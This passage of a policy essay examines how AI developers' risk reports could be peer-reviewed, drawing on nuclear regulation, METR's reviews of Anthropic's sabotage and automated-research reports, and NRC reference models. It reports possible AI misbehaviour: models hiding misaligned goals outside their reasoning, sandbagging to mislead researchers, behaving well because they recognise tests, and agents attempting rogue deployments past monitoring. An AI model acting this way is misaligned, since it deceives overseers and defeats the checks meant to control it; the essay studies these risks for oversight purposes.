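If five developers each published a risk report every four months, and each review took six people five weeks, the 15 reviews a year would take 450 person-weeks, or about ten specialists working full time. Companies of this size could afford that, but few people would qualify under the nuclear rule that a reviewer must have helped to build or manage a similar risk model. Many of those who qualify may have worked for the company under review or own its shares. At first, the organisers could accept people with experience in only one part of the work, such as expert elicitation or safeguard testing, as long as the team as a whole covers every part.

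#### Favours, sabotage and haste

A reviewer might be lenient because the company under review will soon review the reviewer's employer, or might exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's product. Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for companies to trade leniency, but cannot prevent it when there are only five of them. If each team includes people from three of the other four developers, a company has a 75 percent chance of being picked for the next review of any developer that has just reviewed it. With 20 companies and teams still drawn from three, the chance would be 16 percent.

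A developer that fears falling behind its competitors will also not want to lend its best analysts or wait five weeks for a result. If the review is voluntary, the most cautious companies lose analysts and time to it, which gives the least cautious an advantage. The same deadlines should therefore apply to every developer, and the review should start well before a planned release.

### A workable version

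An independent office could maintain a list of qualified reviewers and employ the chairs. For each review, it would draw three reviewers at random from three competing developers and three from universities, evaluation groups or public bodies. It would exclude anyone who had worked for the developer under review in the past two years or had a financial interest in it. The developer could object to a reviewer over a specific conflict of interest but, unlike a nuclear operator, could not approve the team.

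With the chair, the team would have seven members. A finding would need four votes, so the three reviewers from competing developers could not pass or block one by themselves. The office would keep individual votes secret from the developers, including the reviewers' own employers, to make it harder for reviewers to trade favours. It could also give all reviewers the same practice risk model with known errors, and stop using reviewers who missed too many errors or reported too many that were not there.

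The team would work in a clean room, a secure space with computers that the office controls. Reviewers could not bring phones or take notes away. Access would depend on the material:

| Material | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Scenarios, probabilities, expert interviews, summaries of safeguard tests | The whole team |
| Training methods, unreleased models' test scores, release dates | The chair and the three independent reviewers |
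| Working bypasses, details of biological weapons | Two specialists with security clearance |

The drawback of these restrictions is that reviewers from other developers may be the best judges of a training method they are not allowed to see. They could instead submit written questions, and the independent reviewers would report whether the answers were satisfactory. If an important conclusion depended on something that nobody qualified could examine, the team should record that as a finding.

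Reviewers could spend two weeks reading, one week in the clean room and two weeks writing the report. The developer would correct factual errors in the draft, and its comments would appear in an appendix. Two reviewers, at least one of them new, would later check each correction, and the developer could not close a finding just by disagreeing with it.

The regulator would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that gives the number of findings in each part of the risk model, briefly describes each finding without giving details that would help attackers, and lists the findings still open. The summary should also include dissenting opinions, because readers should know if reviewers split four to three on whether a safeguard works.

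### Evaluators and auditors as alternatives

Independent evaluators and paid auditors could review risk models without the developers' help.

| | Rival developers | Independent evaluators | Paid auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | They know how such systems work from the inside | They have no competing product | They are used to checking records and procedures |
| Main weakness | They may trade favours or learn secrets | They have few staff and depend on access | They may want to please the client |
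| Most useful for | Spotting unrealistic assumptions | Testing claims and leading the review | Confirming that safeguards and corrections exist |

Evaluators such as METR have already reviewed parts of developers' risk reports, and using them avoids most of the problems with competition law. But someone who has never run a developer's monitoring system may not know which of its records are unreliable, while an engineer from another developer might spot them immediately.

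Auditing could expand more easily, but auditors' independence depends on who selects and pays them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

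The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It is also easier to measure factory smoke a second time than to repeat an estimate of the probability of a cyberattack. Still, an AI regulator could copy all three changes, whichever kind of reviewer it used. Developers would pay into a common fund, the independent office would assign the reviewers, and a second team would occasionally repeat part of a review without seeing the first team's findings.

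If a regulator could use only one kind of reviewer, independent evaluators would be the safest choice, because gaps in their inside knowledge are easier to fix than a competitor's conflict of interest. The evaluators could fill those gaps by interviewing engineers from other developers about specific assumptions, without giving the engineers a vote or access to the whole risk model.

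## What outside reviewers have found in AI risk reports

The evaluation group METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but it found mistakes, weak evidence and, in one case, a conclusion that the report did not adequately support.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage by its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might take on later. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report.

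For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review and samples from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to depend on. Its follow-up questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report.

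METR graded the major claims on the quality of their evidence and reasoning. It graded a claim "sufficient" if it had only minor issues, and "non-critical" if it had a significant issue that did not invalidate the conclusion. METR graded no claim "critical", which would have meant that an issue was serious enough for METR to disagree with the conclusion.

The main disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a misaligned goal "instinctively", without mentioning it in its reasoning, although METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4. METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because such a model might try to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a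 better opportunity.

An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant and some of them new. Anthropic's revisions and explanations therefore dealt with more than half of the original list. Anthropic also followed METR's advice to summarise some redacted information about how its models differed. METR considered the redactions small and justified.

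### Two reports from early 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published one review of the February version and another of the March version. METR recommended the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. The reviewers also saw five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

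METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and thought several supporting claims needed more analysis. It worried most that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. The reviewers also knew of minor misbehaviour that these tests had missed, which suggested the tests could have missed more.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a short record is weak evidence about catastrophes. Five weeks without an incident, for example, would rule out only rates above about 0.6 a week, or roughly 30 a year. The record is better evidence about frequent, minor misbehaviour, which some users would probably have noticed.

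The May 2026 review was the most critical. It covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic based part of its evidence on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If, for example, 20 employees had all answered no, up to 14 percent of all staff might still have said yes, at 95 percent confidence. If one of the 20 had not answered, that limit would rise only to about 15 percent, so the small sample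 would matter far more than the miscount.

The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Nuclear peer reviewers would record this defect even if they were sure the plant was safe, because they judge the risk model rather than the plant. A developer has less reason to repair the argument if it can point out that METR agrees with the rating.

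### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in the review but did not change its conclusions.

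The November review, on automated research, was part of a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks, which is close to the maximum for a peer review of a new reactor design. METR, however, covered only one of the threats in Anthropic's report. The team saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. It did not ask for or receive access to try unreleased models.

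#### A threshold at twice the normal speed

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and if automation of research is plausibly the cause.

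Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

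The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

It was hard to be more definite because METR's own estimates varied widely. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main index of benchmark results gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that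 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The NRC examines results more closely when they are near a limit. Under that practice, the private estimate alone would have justified extra scrutiny in August, whether it was above or below the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, read the published results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, rather than on observations of current models. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so a reviewer has to ask for the developer's forecasts as well as its measurements.

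### The kinds of defect found

The table sorts the main findings into categories that a nuclear reviewer would recognise.

| Category | Finding | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic considered full automation of research but missed a large speed-up before it | May 2026 |
| Data | The staff survey was small and coarse, and a missing answer counted as a "no" | May 2026 |
| Data | The model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests | March 2026 |
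| Assumptions | A model with bad intentions would reveal them in its written reasoning | October 2025 |
| Assumptions | A misaligned model would gain little by hiding its abilities | October 2025 |
| Documentation | It was unclear which pieces of evidence the conclusion depended on | October 2025 |
| Documentation | The public wording left out doubts in the private version | November 2026 |

A developer can fix most documentation problems by rewriting a paragraph. The possible effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested is much harder to address, because doing so requires new experiments and perhaps methods that don't exist yet. A falling number of open issues can therefore look like progress even if the developer has resolved only the easy ones. Reviewers should count findings that need new evidence separately.

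Every review should compare the public and private versions. In the November investigation, this comparison required far less access than the rest of the work and produced a finding that any reader can understand.

### Who controls what the public sees

Reviewers have worked under several different sets of terms.

| Work | Developer's rights over publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit the text | METR approved the final version |
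| METR's review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| METR's work on automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | It redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Too early to tell |
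| Four groups embedded at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Too early to tell |

METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary for Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

Anthropic had the strongest formal powers over the October review but used none of them. It had weaker powers over the November work but withheld much more, probably because the November team had seen data that competitors would value, while the October reviewers had only the internal report to draw on. Giving reviewers better access can therefore leave the public with a conclusion it can't check.

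METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

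A developer's power to veto reviews does harm even if it is never used, because readers see only the reviews the developer allowed and cannot tell how many unfavourable ones, if any, it stopped. The rule that lets METR disclose redactions, and say whether its findings depend on them, is an improvement because readers can at least see where the gaps are.

#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six people received this access, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

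OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

These terms are better than a veto, but how well they work depends largely on how the companies interpret them. Even a short redaction can remove the one figure that supports a conclusion. Reviewers should therefore judge redactions by their effect on the argument, as METR did in 2025 when it assessed whether any redactions were material to its disagreements with the report.

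METR took no payment for the November work, so it had no paying client to please. It did receive free use of Anthropic's models, and it uses the access and tokens that companies provide for its evaluations, research and engineering. But it depends more on access. Anthropic could decline individual requests in the November investigation, and a developer can choose not to invite a reviewer back. A legal right of access would change that, whereas a common fund for reviewers' fees would not.

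### One review of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested whether several competitors would accept the same review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered February 16 to March 16. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read those models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

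The pilot's conclusion that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a rogue deployment contains no number, so the complaint about the developers' verbal ratings applies to it too. After one month, an overall probability would have been largely a guess, but an estimated range for how often a company's monitoring would catch an agent attempting a rogue deployment would have helped the next reviewer.

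### What a nuclear peer review adds

METR had to invent its own grades because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear standard. Its 2025 scale measures how much a defect affects the conclusion, whereas nuclear reviewers also grade a model against fixed requirements, whatever total it produces. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies do not make standardised claims about risk and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control. That is a good reason to be modest about what an audit can prove, but a weaker reason to delay a standard, since rules on counting missing survey answers or stating private doubts publicly don't depend on solving the measurement problem.

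There is also no formal way to close a finding. In March and May, METR reviewed changes that it expected Anthropic to publish, and promised another review only if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Under the nuclear procedure, qualified reviewers would have checked each correction, and Anthropic's August report would have had to address any finding still open. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

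The largest difference is that no regulator uses the result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time. After the November review, he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

Nuclear peer-review reports are normally confidential too, but the NRC can audit the risk model they cover. No public authority had to examine the evidence behind METR's November conclusions before Anthropic decided what to do next.

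## Building a government reference model to check developers' estimates

Peer reviewers, even outside ones, work from the developer's risk model. A regulator can also build a separate one, called a reference model, and compare the two. The NRC has a reference model for every operating nuclear plant in the United States.

### The NRC's own models

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models are PRAs of individual plants. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) reports 67 for operating plants and six for new designs. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, builds and updates them for the NRC. It also maintains SAPHIRE, the software that runs them. NASA uses SAPHIRE too.

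All the models follow the same conventions for event trees, fault trees and names, and they start from industry-average failure data. An analyst who knows one model can therefore use any of them, and can run the same analysis for many plants at once. If an event requires it, the analyst replaces an average with a figure for the plant involved. The models for operating plants all cover accidents caused by equipment failures, high winds and earthquakes, up to the point of core damage, but only 23 cover fires.

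In 2016 the NRC considered giving up SPAR to save money. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017), the industry wanted to supply its own results instead. The NRC refused, because using them without independent verification would conflict with its role as an independent regulator. Another option was for the NRC to run the operators' models itself, but one internal estimate put the first-year cost at $6.5 million to $16.9 million, compared with $5.4 million for SPAR, partly because operators use at least four different software packages.

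#### Inspection findings and precursors

When inspectors find that an operator has neglected a problem, NRC analysts use SPAR to calculate how much the problem raised the probability of core damage. The result helps determine whether the finding is rated green (an increase below 10⁻⁶), white (up to 10⁻⁵), yellow (up to 10⁻⁴) or red (anything higher). A worse rating brings more inspections.

The NRC also uses SPAR for precursor analysis, which estimates how close an event came to causing core damage. Lewis and colleagues recommended such analysis in 1978, and the NRC began it the following year. For an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate the extra risk over the time it was broken.

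Suppose one of the two generators in the earlier grid-failure example is broken for 30 days without anyone noticing. The probability of having no working generator rises from 0.002 to 0.03, and the frequency of core damage rises by about 2.03 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Over 30 days, that adds 2.03 × 10⁻⁴ × 30/365, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, to the probability of core damage. (These numbers are illustrative.) The NRC counts such a condition as a precursor if the increase is at least 10⁻⁶, and reports the condition to Congress if the increase is at least 10⁻³.

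Most events never reach a full analysis. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from operators in 2024. Initial screening removed 141 and left 24 to analyse. The NRC keeps a public database of every precursor it has identified since the program began, according to its page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

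### The disagreement over V.C. Summer

On November 2, 2022, a diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina leaked fuel from a cracked pipe during a 24-hour test, and staff stopped it after about six hours. Similar cracks had appeared in 2003, 2014 and 2020, and each time the plant replaced the broken part without correcting the underlying weakness.

In NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), an inspection report from October, the agency estimated that the fault had raised the probability of core damage by 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ over 162 days, a preliminary yellow. Fires accounted for 96 percent of the increase. The analyst then varied the main assumptions:

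| Assumption | Increase in core damage probability |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No credit for the hours the generator would have run before failing | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Staff twice as likely to fail to connect a backup power line | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No credit for portable emergency equipment | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Values from the plant owner's model for the most important inputs | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

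In the last row, the owner, Dominion Energy, put the chance of staff losing control of the steam-driven pump after its batteries ran down at 1.6 percent, against 30 percent in SPAR. But it thought staff were more likely to fail to connect the backup line, so its values together raised the total slightly. Dominion's first estimate was close to the NRC's.

Dominion then commissioned a new analysis from a consultancy and submitted it in *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (2023). The main change was to count portable generators and pumps, which American plants had acquired after Fukushima and which Dominion's model had left out. The NRC had already counted this equipment, but it made little difference in SPAR because the steam-driven pump failed early in the most important accident sequences, before staff could set the equipment up.

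In December the agency lowered the finding to white. Its announcement, NRC (2023), cites Dominion's analysis showing that the generator could have run for six hours in an emergency. The NRC had assumed nine hours for the last part of the period, so the dispute was probably more about what staff could do in those hours than about how long the generator could run. The announcement gives no new figure, but a white finding implies that the estimate fell to about a third of the original or less.

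The two sides settled the case in twelve weeks because the NRC had published its assumptions and Dominion could answer them. Since June 2026, operators have had a shorter route. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes an optional call in which the operator can choose to go straight to a final determination.

The case also shows how an operator's extra knowledge can favour the operator. The consultancy's stated scope included "refinements to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk". For instance, it removed more than a hundred pairings of a fire source with equipment it might damage, mostly because inspections or drawings showed that the two were too far apart. Each deletion may have been correct, but an analyst who looks only for reasons to lower an estimate will usually find some.

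### Where the reference model falls short

SPAR models depend on information from the companies they are meant to check. NRC's 2015 *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* explains that staff compare the models' results with results that operators volunteer. They compare total core damage frequency, the probability of core damage after each type of initiating event, and the most important combinations of failures.

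The system fault trees are also generally less detailed than the operators', although some SPAR models treat shared causes of failure and grid failures more thoroughly. Before analysing the V.C. Summer fault, the NRC had to add a backup power line and extra connections between transformers to its SPAR model. Some people in the industry say SPAR's simplicity makes its estimates too high. NRC staff told the Inspector General that less detail does not necessarily have this effect, and that most differences come from input assumptions and the boundaries of each analysis.

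Shared errors are harder to find. By 2015 the NRC had begun to build the fire sections of some SPAR models from operators' fire PRAs, apparently including V.C. Summer's. If an operator wrongly assumes that a fire can reach a cable, the NRC's model may contain the same mistake. Both sides also use equipment data that operators report. The NRC works with EPRI to resolve the technical issues behind the main differences between the two sets of models. This probably improves both sets, but any error in an agreed method will appear in both.

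### Designing an AI reference model

SPAR grew out of simplified event trees from the early 1980s. An AI reference model could also start simply, with a library of perhaps 20 generic scenarios, such as ransomware against a hospital or sabotage of a water company. Every scenario would have the same main steps, and a government body would hold a default value for each step. Reviewers would then enter the developer's evidence.

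| Input | Government's default | Developer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts | Intelligence and police records | Banned accounts, blocked requests |
| Uplift | Government tests of several AI models | Tests of this model with safeguards removed |
| Safeguard failure | Pooled results from all developers | Its own tests, logs and repair times |
| Success against the victim's defences | Investigations of past attacks | Usually none |
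| Damage | Insurance, health and economic data | Usually none |

Pooled safeguard results would serve the same purpose as the nuclear industry's averages. Suppose they give a Beta(2, 98) distribution for the failure rate, with a mean of 2 percent. If a developer's safeguard then stops all 300 requests in a suitable test, updating gives Beta(2, 398), with a mean of 0.5 percent. The reference model would then reflect the developer's result without assuming that the safeguard is perfect.

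The government should repeat some of the developer's tests itself. Otherwise a flaw in those tests, such as a model behaving well because it recognised that it was being tested, would carry over into the reference model. The reviewer should also label every input as independent or developer-supplied, so that readers can see how much of the result is an independent check.

A government should model misuse scenarios first, because it has information about attackers that developers lack. It has no comparable advantage for loss of control. It could still use a reference model to lay out the steps by which an AI agent might escape monitoring and to compare developers' evidence for each step, but its estimate of the total risk would be as speculative as a developer's.

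The same library could support precursor analysis. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reference model puts the frequency of a successful biological attack through contractors' accounts at 0.0002 a year with working filters and 0.002 without them. An eleven-month gap in filtering, like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, would then add 0.0018 × 11/12, or about 0.0017, to the probability of an attack. This figure measures what the gap could have allowed, so a later search that found no misuse would not lower it. A regulator could use it to decide which incidents deserve a full investigation.

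#### Classified intelligence

Developers see what happens on their own systems, but intelligence agencies may know about groups that failed, used a competitor's model, or are still looking for a way to start. They may also know whether a state has stolen an AI model's weights, or whether a group that asks about pathogens has a laboratory. This information would improve estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts, which are among the weakest estimates in misuse models. Agencies miss groups too, so the number of known groups is a minimum.

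The threat data would need secure handling, as would working bypasses, details of biological weapons and any ranking of the easiest routes to an attack. Even the totals can reveal secrets, because a developer that knows the reference uses a success probability of 0.0005 and gives 0.02 successful attacks a year can divide the second by the first to learn that the government expects 40 attempts a year. The regulator should therefore give uncleared staff only broad ranges and limit how often a developer can submit new inputs.

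Classified inputs make disputes harder to settle than at V.C. Summer, because a developer cannot correct an assumption it is not allowed to see. At least two people at each developer should have security clearance and permission to challenge these inputs. The rest of the reference model, including its structure and a set of unclassified default values, could be public.

### Finding the source of a tenfold difference

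Suppose a developer estimates 0.002 successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure, and the reference gives 0.02. (All the numbers in this comparison are illustrative.) The totals differ by a factor of 10, which the reviewer splits into its parts:

| | Developer | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Success probability per attempt | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 |
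| Successful attacks per year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 |

Correcting only the number of attempts would raise the developer's estimate to 0.004, while correcting only the success probability would raise it to 0.01, so the reviewer should start with the success probability. In both models, 1 percent of attackers who get past the safeguards go on to succeed. But the share who get past the safeguards is 1 percent in the developer's model and 5 percent in the reference model. This difference accounts for the whole factor of 5, and the reviewer can ask for the tests behind the developer's figure.

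The reviewer finds that the developer's 1 percent comes from a fixed list of requests, while the reference model's 5 percent is an average for attackers who change their approach. The reviewer commissions a new test with adaptive attackers, which gives 3 percent. The developer had counted only the attempts it detected, and it accepts the government's figure of 40. The revised estimate is 40 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.012 a year. This is six times the developer's original figure but lower than the reference model's, so both estimates needed correcting. If the regulator's limit were 0.01 a year, the review would also have changed the decision.

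Reviewers should compare the models' inputs even when the totals agree. For example, a developer might estimate 20 attempts, each with a success probability of 0.0005, while the reference model uses 100 attempts, each with a probability of 0.0001. Both give 0.01 expected successes, although each input differs by a factor of 5.

The comparison cannot reveal an error that both models share. If the 1 percent in the final step should be 5 percent, both original totals are five times too low, but the ratio between them is still 10. Reviewers need outside evidence for any value that the two models take from the same source.

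### Several models instead of one

Climate research centres in many countries run the same emissions scenarios on their own models and compare the results. An AI regulator could similarly pay three or four universities or institutes to model the same misuse scenario separately. The spread of their estimates would show how much the answer depends on the modellers' choices, which the regulator could not see from a single reference model.

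Agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models. If the errors of *n* equally good models have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even fifty are equivalent to fewer than two. Climate models have this problem because some of them share code. AI risk models would have it if they all used the same benchmarks and asked the same few experts.

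Varying the methods would therefore help more than adding teams. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares scenario-based estimates with Bayesian networks, and a regulator could commission one of each. Climate models can also be tested against a long record of past temperatures, while models of AI catastrophes have no similar record. One well-documented reference model is more practical for routine reviews, but the extra models are worth their cost for the few scenarios that could decide whether a regulator allows a release.

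### Having insurers price AI scenarios

Another proposal, from *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), is for the US government to copy an exercise from its terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider, whose service returns within a week.

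All but small insurers have had to participate since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part that year, while a similar private exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had 57 participants in 2023. The program spends only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The theory comes from an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the main obstacle in AI risk analysis is that nobody can list the possible catastrophes, partly because people infer future risks only from past ones. It proposes generating and refining scenarios systematically, and combining this with the quantitative work of insurance underwriting. A reference library would benefit from such an exercise, since every new scenario could be added to it.

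In the terrorism exercise, insurers assume that the attack has happened and estimate the losses. Copying it would give an AI regulator better estimates of damage but no estimate of probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes, but it probably could not do so unless insurers also had to judge how likely each scenario was.

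The Treasury could ask what insurers would charge to cover the event. If an insurer wanted $30 million a year for a policy that paid $10 billion, its estimate of the annual probability would normally be below 0.3 percent, because the premium also must cover costs and profit. But insurers charge more when they have little data, so a high premium might reflect their uncertainty more than the risk. Insured losses also leave out much of the harm from a pandemic or a lasting loss of human control.

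Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes, unlike most terrorist attacks, could be global and could trigger one another. They answer that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001, and that the losses from a cyberattack or a bioweapon resemble ones insurers already study. That is a good reason to try the exercise on cyberattacks first, though it would supply only one part of a reference model.

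### Objections

#### False authority

People may treat the government's estimate as the correct one. The NRC's estimate for V.C. Summer was wrong enough to change the finding's colour, and the NRC had far better data than an AI regulator would have. The regulator should therefore publish ranges and assumptions with every estimate, and should never approve a system merely because its model agrees with the developer's. If a developer's estimate is higher than the reference, the regulator should not let the developer lower that estimate without new evidence.

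The reference model also needs reviewers. In 2010 the NRC and industry experts checked two representative SPAR models against the consensus standard. The NRC did not finish the most important improvements until August 2015, a pace that would be far too slow for AI.

#### Cost

SPAR is cheap because it covers plants that change slowly and uses data the industry already collects. An AI version would cost more because it would need its own tests, secure computers and analysts with rare skills. Finding the staff would be harder than funding the work. Even at ten times SPAR's cost, or roughly $50 million a year, an AI version would cost little compared with what the largest developers spend on training.

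#### Tuning to the reference

Once developers know how the reference works, they can adjust their own risk models to match it. They might also train an AI model to do badly on the benchmark the reference uses while the model's other hacking skills improve. The regulator should keep some test tasks secret and replace them regularly. Each developer should also submit its estimate before it sees the reference's result, so that the first comparison is between two separate estimates.

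The regulator should record whether each later change to a developer's model raises or lowers the risk estimate. If honest corrections were equally likely to do either, the chance that nine or more out of ten would lower it is only about 1 percent. A developer whose changes show that pattern may have a good explanation, but the reviewer should ask for it. The regulator should keep the same record for its own model, because staff who constantly compare it with developers' models may gradually remove the differences that made it useful.

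#### Obsolescence

In 2015 the NRC made major updates to six SPAR models. Its goal was 10 to 12, but it lacked the resources. At six a year, updating all 67 would take about 11 years. By 2024 the NRC was working towards 12 a year, but updating them all at that rate would still take almost six years. This pace is tolerable for power plants, and staff make smaller changes when a particular event requires them, but a developer may release several AI models in a year.

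The library's generic structure would go out of date more slowly than its numbers. Ransomware groups will still need to enter a network before they can encrypt it, even if their success rate doubles in six months. The regulator could therefore revise the structure once a year and give each number an expiry date, perhaps three months for uplift and a year for damage. If it cannot renew a number in time, it should stop using the scenarios that depend on that number, because an outdated reference could make a developer's accurate estimate look wrong.

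## Keeping the risk model in step with a changing AI system

A developer's risk model goes out of date as the AI system changes. Nuclear operators face the same problem, though their plants change more slowly, and they deal with it through configuration control.

### How nuclear operators keep a PRA current

A plant's calculated risk can change because new operating data alter the failure rates, because the operator changes the plant or its procedures, or because analysts improve their methods. The NRC therefore expects operators to monitor the information their PRA depends on, decide when to update it, control the versions of the software that runs it, and keep a history of changes.

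An operator does not have to update the PRA after every plant change, but it has to consider the changes together because several small ones can add up. In a request to the NRC, the operator lists the permanent changes that the PRA does not yet include and uses a sensitivity study to explain why they do not affect the results that support the request. A slightly outdated PRA can therefore be acceptable for one request but not for another.

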